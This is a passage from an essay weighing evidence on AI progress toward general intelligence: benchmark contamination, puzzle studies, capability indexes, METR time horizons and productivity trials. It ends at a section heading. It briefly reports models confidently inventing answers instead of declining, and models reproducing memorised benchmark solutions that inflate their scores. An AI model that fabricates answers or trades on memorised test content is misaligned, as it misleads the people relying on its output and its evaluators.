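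The Apple researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically, and the results fit that explanation. A model that has seen thousands of school problems will have learned that nearly every number in them is needed for the answer. Pupils learn this too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and 76 of them worked out an answer from the numbers of animals. The children had learned what school problems are usually like and relied on that when they should have thought about the question, but we would not conclude that they were unable to reason. The models may be making the same kind of mistake, although a system that someone relies on to do accounts should not make it.

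Later tests found the same weakness in reasoning models, to a smaller degree. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The error rate of DeepSeek's R1 roughly tripled, from about 1.5% to 4.5%, though the model still got more than 95% of the problems right.

The same year, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues at Princeton tried a harder kind of change, editing 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked but the wording stayed almost the same. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by 16 percentage points, partly because models applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. The new problems were also harder, so some of the drop would have occurred even in a model with no memory of the originals.

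### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues, then at Princeton, reasoned that because language models learned by predicting text, they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their eleven tasks was decoding a simple cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that A becomes N. A short program decodes sense and nonsense equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It often replaced the correct answer with a more natural sentence. GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It was right about a third of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but almost never when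 the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

These results rule out that GPT-4 was simply running the procedure, but it must have done some decoding to get even 13% of the unlikely sentences right, because the chance of guessing a whole sentence is practically zero. Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues, including McCoy, concluded in 2024 that models both recall text and carry out the procedure. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy ranged from 26% on the least likely answers to 70% on the most likely.

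McCoy's team repeated the tests later that year on o1-preview, which scored between 47% and 92% on the cipher, again depending on how likely the answer was. The studies did not use identical materials, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Performance improved a great deal on both likely and unlikely answers, but the gap between them stayed at around 40 points. On the hardest sentences, o1-preview did nearly as well as GPT-4 had done on the easiest. Its performance no longer depended much on how common a task was, except on harder versions of the tasks.

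Training on prediction evidently still affects models after developers add reinforcement learning. The improvement on unlikely answers matters more for judging progress toward AGI than the remaining gap does, because the right answer in unfamiliar work is usually not what one would expect to read.

### Towers, boats and output limits

Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and others at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, and many commentators took it as proof that reasoning models do not reason. The paper used four puzzles that can be made larger step by step without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 20 need more than a million.

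The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without extended reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes. Both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct algorithm did not help much.

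Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he had begun as a joke and which named Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. His two main objections were serious. He argued that the river-crossing puzzle, in which the player ferries pairs of people across in a small boat under certain rules, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. He also argued that writing out every move for a large tower takes more text than a model can produce. When he asked for a short program that would generate the moves for 15 disks, the models succeeded.

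The first objection is decisive for the cases it covers, but the second explains less than its supporters supposed. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, which at roughly ten tokens a move is enough for 12 disks but not 13, yet accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks. Models also used up tokens working through the moves before answering, but they still ran into trouble at around eight disks when Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated the experiments in July 2025 and let them give the solution in smaller pieces. The same team also removed the impossible cases from the river crossing test, and the models then easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

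A long list of moves is also an odd measure of reasoning, because after the first few disks it mostly tests whether the model can avoid slips, which is the problem behind the argument about compounding errors. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk tower, all 1,048,575 moves of it, without an error. They gave a small language model the strategy and had it produce one move per call, repeating each call until one answer was far enough ahead in the votes. The result shows that systems built from language models can get past the length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke down, but it doesn't show that they can plan, since this system did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle.

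These replies weaken one of Apple's findings less than the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but often went wrong within about five moves in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The team suggested that the tower had appeared far more often in the model's training data. That may be right, since the tower is a standard exercise in programming courses. But the river crossing also allows more wrong moves at each step, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

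### Evidence of contamination, and problems with no answer to copy

The simplest way to detect contamination is to test models on new questions of the same difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM-8K in 2024, with about 1,200 new problems. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on them. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the original questions, as one would expect if they had been trained on it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination had inflated some scores but was not the main reason the best models could do school maths.

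Memorisation can be a bigger problem on tests that draw on public material. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and the human fixes for those bugs are already online. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on this test. It had found that every leading model it checked, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory, which makes models look better than they are. It also found that many of the tasks models failed had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which makes models look worse.

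Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes what it calls overfitting on knowledge, in which a model has learned so much about the public puzzles that it has an advantage on the private ones. ARC Prize sends models the puzzles as grids of digits and does not mention colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by the colours that ARC's website uses for them. Its training data had therefore evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

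Something similar may have helped Claude Opus 5 with the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public, and compares its scores with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 had no clear lead over Kimi K3 or Fable 5, and improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot establish how Anthropic trained the model.

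GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing in the games puzzled OpenAI partly because the same model had proved the long-standing cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture holds that, in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. The model may well have assembled the proof from techniques it had read about, as human mathematicians do, but nobody had solved the problem before, so there was no proof to copy. The result is a counterexample to the strict claim that models only reproduce their training data. It is still an open question whether models generalise much better in subjects where they have practised a great deal.

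Researchers can test this weaker claim most cleanly in small networks, because they know everything in the training data. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained a small transformer to apply operations to strings of letters, such as moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order, and to write out its steps. It was always right on combinations of operations it had practised, but almost always wrong on new combinations of the same operations. A little extra training on the new combinations corrected these errors, which suggests that the network had learned particular sequences rather than operations it could combine.

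Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had obtained a more encouraging result in 2023. They invented tiny languages in which one word might mean a red dot and another "do that three times", and asked people to interpret new phrases after seeing a few examples. People got about 80% right. A standard transformer did about as well after practising on many such languages, in which the meanings kept changing so that remembering old ones did not help. But it still failed on kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing much longer sequences than it had seen in training. Both networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model, so neither result necessarily carries over to one. Together the results suggest that whether a transformer learns to combine what it knows depends greatly on whether its training rewards doing so.

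ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores on the day of release will be especially informative, because developers will not yet have been able to train for the format. Leading models initially scored around 3% on the second version and below 1% on the third. If they start far higher on the fourth, and people find its tasks manageable, it will be much harder to argue that each earlier success came from practice at one kind of puzzle.

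## Measurements of progress across many tasks since 2020

The ARC puzzles and games test a few abilities at a time, but the claim that AI has made little progress in recent years covers many. Checking it means repeating the same measurements over several years. This is awkward because today's leading models saturate easier tests, and a test hard enough to distinguish between those models would have given every 2020 model a score near zero.

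### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can compare old and new models even though they were mostly tested on different benchmarks, because enough models were tested on both old and new ones to show how much harder the new ones are. Examiners use the same method, item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different papers.

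The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. A program then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects a score, so Epoch AI could choose the units freely. It put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

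How much a one-point gain in capability raises a model's score on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. By the formula, a year at that pace takes a model from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI, or from 50% to 75% on WeirdML. Two months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched it. Fifteen months before the record, GPT-5 had scored 150. A rise of 14 points a year from there would have led to about 168, so progress at the top was somewhat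 faster than the trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such a scale to detect sudden accelerations, including any caused by AI speeding up AI research. METR looked for such an acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so even the low end is an acceleration. METR warned that this index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much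 of the assessment.

The index has no natural zero, so a model that scores 174 cannot be called 16% more capable than one that scores 150. It also has no mark for human level, and a single number could hardly provide one. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC's first puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science and poorly on the puzzles, so one scale cannot rank people and models correctly on both.

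### How long a task an agent can do

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture, the working time of a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then gives an AI agent six tries at every task and fits a curve to the results. For a task of length *t*, the curve has the form

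chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *T*. If *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one. The horizon describes how hard the work is. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

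Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these horizons:

| Model | Released | Length of software task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, in just under three years. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks, raising the number expected to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). With the larger set, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023, the latter being almost a sevenfold increase each year.

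The two measures of progress agree well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, fourteen points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. Forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had tested, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest that progress on software tasks kept pace with progress on other tasks.

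The recent horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few tasks that could show the limit of its ability. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis to test how much it depends on the times humans took to complete the tasks. METR treats these times as exact, though some come from only a few attempts, and it ignores failed attempts. Counting the failures makes the hard tasks look harder and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as professionals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less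 than 10% in all these variations. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, and at the recent pace a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth was faster than METR's figures suggest.

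*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put the latest growth at tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so cheaply. Growth showed no sign of stalling by November 2026, when METR published results on a new set with far longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

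### Two exams meant to last

The fourth and hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Epoch AI revised the problems between the two measurements, so the figures are not strictly comparable. It puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43%, so a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57%. If errors were as common in the fourth tier, the corrected score for the best model of July 2025 would still have been only about 9%.

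The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects for Humanity's Last Exam. The answers are short and easy to mark, but hard to look up. OpenAI's o1 led the first results in early 2025 with about 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the best score as of February 2026 as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, compared with about 90% for human experts, presumably each in their own subject. That November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

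The low starting point was partly an effect of how the organisers chose the questions. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that they tried each one on leading AI models and rejected it if a model got it right. A new model no better than those would still have got a few right, because it would have failed on different questions, so a rise from 3% to 8% would mean very little. This effect does not easily explain a rise from 8% to 74%, even allowing for the tools. The exam also contained some faulty questions, and its makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on that set when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it in October.

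### Open problems, old ciphers and a robot body

Exam questions have known answers, but in 2026 AI also began to settle problems that nobody had solved. These were more numerous and more important than the isolated Erdős problems that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had discounted.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that the number can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

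By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that one polynomial map of space can be undone by another if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point, has the same non-zero value everywhere. Anyone can verify a counterexample with a short calculation, but the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force was highly unlikely to find this one. So "rapid search", as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors described the earlier proofs, does not explain this result well.

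On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of much of computer science, which held that no method can solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT without taking exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. In November the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. P versus NP and several other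 famous problems are still open.

AI models have also succeeded at tasks outside mathematics, so a sceptic cannot dismiss their progress as mere skill at a formal game, like chess, at which a machine can excel without being general. GPT-6 Astra, the model that finished FrontierMath, also helped the engineer Carter Church decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. In October the news agency AFP reported that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. In November Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

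Fable 5.2 has a similar range. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics and controlled robots that worked a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor scored 27.6%, and most AI systems designed specifically for robots did worse than Fable 5.2. It also scored 51.4% on a test of office workflows. In one experiment, it directed more than a thousand copies of itself for eight days, and together they wrote an operating system that starts up on a laptop.

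Gato's developers trained it on examples of its tasks, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks for which it had no explicit training. If so, this is much closer to the kind of generalisation that Bouchard asked for. A humanoid that fails 39% of the time in a simulation is no use in a warehouse, and Wooldridge could still ask for a demonstration that it can find the kitchen. But models like these do not fit his description of progress as confined to narrow AI.

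### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* sets an endpoint, which the other measures lack. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and lists tasks for each. A system that could do all the tasks would score 100%. Hendrycks and his co-authors took the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

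| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

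The total doubled in about two and a half years, with scores rising in seven of the ten domains. The paper calls this "rapid progress". One of its authors is Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of claims that AGI is close.

Both models scored zero for storing memories because they could not do tasks such as recalling the ending of a draft novel that the user had shown them the day before. This is the weakness Patel complained of. Developers work around it by putting huge amounts of text into the model's working memory. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they become too expensive and unreliable when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

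Averaging hides this kind of gap. Two other methods give an overall score of zero if any domain scores zero. One is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The other, which is stricter, counts only the lowest score. The table applies all three methods to GPT-5 and to some invented profiles, with each domain now scored out of 100%.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
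|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Perfect in nine domains, zero in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 57% in every domain | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A modest improvement in memory would raise GPT-5's average by three points and its geometric mean by 54. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

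Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a middle way. He uses the generalised mean,

[(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*]^(1/*p*),

which is the ordinary average when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and punishes weak domains more severely as *p* becomes negative. Averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. These figures are lower than the paper's, but the relative improvement is greater, more than threefold.

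However, his geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends heavily on the tiny positive number that his formula substitutes for a score of zero. Keeping the zero would make the mean 0%, and replacing it with 1% would make it about 39%. He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. Leading models now score above 90% on that test, and nobody has shown that their long-term memory improved to match, so the similarity between GPT-5's scores was probably a coincidence.

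Averaging scores across abilities is a fairer way to test the claim that little has changed, since a rule that disqualifies a system for failing in any one area would have recorded no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, however much the other areas improved. The stricter rule makes more sense for judging whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition this way, as requiring parity with a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities, and concludes that the systems of 2025 do not pass.

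The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official total. Their mathematical discoveries would not raise it, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The definition requires only what an educated person can do, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would earn no extra marks. Any change in the total would depend mainly on memory, vision and speed.

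### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Nearly all of these measures depend on tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this a main objection to the time horizons. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom impose tight limits on resources, and rarely attach severe consequences to a mistake. METR acknowledged all this in its original paper. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative sample, but ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that this affects the level of the horizons much more than their growth.

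The reliance on checkable tasks is the more serious problem. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models are likely to improve fastest on what the tests measure. METR's November 2026 update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with two colleagues has described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, said he was not surprised.

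Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. With 80% success, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from Epoch AI's index and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project well may need only a tenth as long. The remaining factor of three or four is presumably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

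The same records also show improvement on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's curve with *b* equal to 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success, and the odds on the shorter tasks rose 2.9-fold in those seven months. At METR's doubling time since 2023, the expected rise would be about threefold. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks but keep failing some easy ones.

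The benchmarks therefore do overstate the level of ability, but this objection is a less convincing reason to think that ability outside the tests has not improved. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months on work that nobody had designed as a test.

A related complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. A comment published with Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says this rate is transformative for a researcher who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company whose product goes straight to customers. METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% horizons, but they have grown at a similar rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours in early 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview.

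### Models that guess

A person who doesn't know something can say so. Artificial Analysis tests whether models do this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines 20, its rate is 50%. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%.

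About a year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a confident invention rate of 88%. The difference between the two Gemini models is evidently a sign that a developer can teach a language model to decline questions instead of inventing answers. This makes it hard to maintain, as sceptics often do, that confident invention is inherent in a machine that predicts text. The rate should always be reported with the number of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect 0%.

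Sceptics are still right that models can improve on general scores without becoming more honest about what they don't know. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models in November 2026, yet when Astra did not have the right answer, it made one up more often than not. Made-up answers barely affect a model's score on the capability indexes, because most of their tests reward right answers and usually treat a wrong answer the same as a blank, but people who rely on the answers will notice the difference much more.

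### Speed and distance

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from about the end of 2024, accepts that progress is astonishingly fast but denies that AGI is near, comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. It argues that people misjudge the distance because they only test AI on tasks it is in a position to attempt. Few people think of asking it to manage a class of eight-year-olds or sort out a team that works badly together. Similarly, a robot that won Olympic gold medals for skiing, gymnastics and swimming might seem about to win everything, even if it had never played a sport with opponents or team-mates.

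Some of the essay's examples depend on a model's access to information. A model cannot reminisce with an old friend if it has no record of the friendship, and one reader replied that a model given years of messages and photographs might do it quite well. The list is also dated, since hardly anyone at the time would have asked a language model to control a body.

However, a rise from 150 to 174 doesn't show what number AGI would have, and no time horizon on software tasks marks the arrival of general intelligence. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If progress were steady, a gap that size might take many decades to close.

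A large gap in time horizons between fields does not by itself imply a long wait, because exponential growth can close it quickly. Suppose the horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than the horizon for software. It would have to double about ten times to reach software's current level, which would take about three and a half years at one doubling every 131 days. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at different levels.

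The calculation only applies to abilities that are already growing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, while the score for reasoning about new problems rose from zero with GPT-4 to 7 out of 10 with GPT-5. An ability that stays at zero has no doubling time, and nobody can predict from the growth of other abilities when it will start to improve.

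## What AI systems in use at work show

Sceptics who distrust benchmarks often look to the economy instead. They argue that if AI were close to general intelligence, companies would by now need far fewer people, or get far more done with the same number, and the change would appear in national statistics. Because those statistics have hardly moved, they conclude that AI must still be far from general intelligence.

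That conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

- A system close to general intelligence could do most of the work that people do at a computer.
- Employers would soon use it for that work.
- This would change output, employment or pay enough to stand out in the statistics.
- The statistics show no such change.

Under OpenAI's economic definition, the claim about ability is true of AGI but less clearly true of a system that is only close to it. An AI that could do nine-tenths of every job might count as very close, but an employer would still need somebody to do the rest.

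### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

Any effect should appear early in programming, which language models do well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. Each worked on an open-source project they already knew well. They had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

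The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring

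(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time their work took by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. The work actually took about 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Sceptics have cited this result widely, and it is good evidence that people cannot reliably judge how much AI helps them, but it is much weaker evidence about AI at work in general. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five, among them the programmers' deep familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. Someone who has spent five years on a program needs little help finding their way around it, but a newcomer might have gained. Erik Brynjolfsson,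 Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with much larger gains for novices and little for the most experienced.

### The programmers who would not go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

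| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Those of the original group who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI saved time, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

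*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found a similar pattern in the tasks that the programmers did submit. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks for which the programmers had expected AI to save substantial time. If they held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, the true saving was probably larger. But reluctance to give up a tool does not prove that it saves time, since the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

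METR has since tried other methods. In January 2026 it used records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate that seven of its technical staff had done AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR (2026) treats this range as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most and use it for things they would not otherwise have done.

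In a survey that spring, 349 technical workers estimated separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR (2026) doubts even the lower figures. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

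Simple arithmetic explains why large gains on some tasks can leave a job nearly unchanged. If AI makes a fraction *f* of someone's work *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code, and does that part ten times as fast, gets through the whole job only 1.37 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.43, because meetings, planning and checking take as long as before. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the job would go more than five times as fast. The effect on a whole job therefore depends heavily on how many of its tasks AI can help with, which gives the sceptics' argument some force. A very large rise in productivity across many occupations would be a sign of breadth, and nobody has yet measured one.

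### Whole freelance projects

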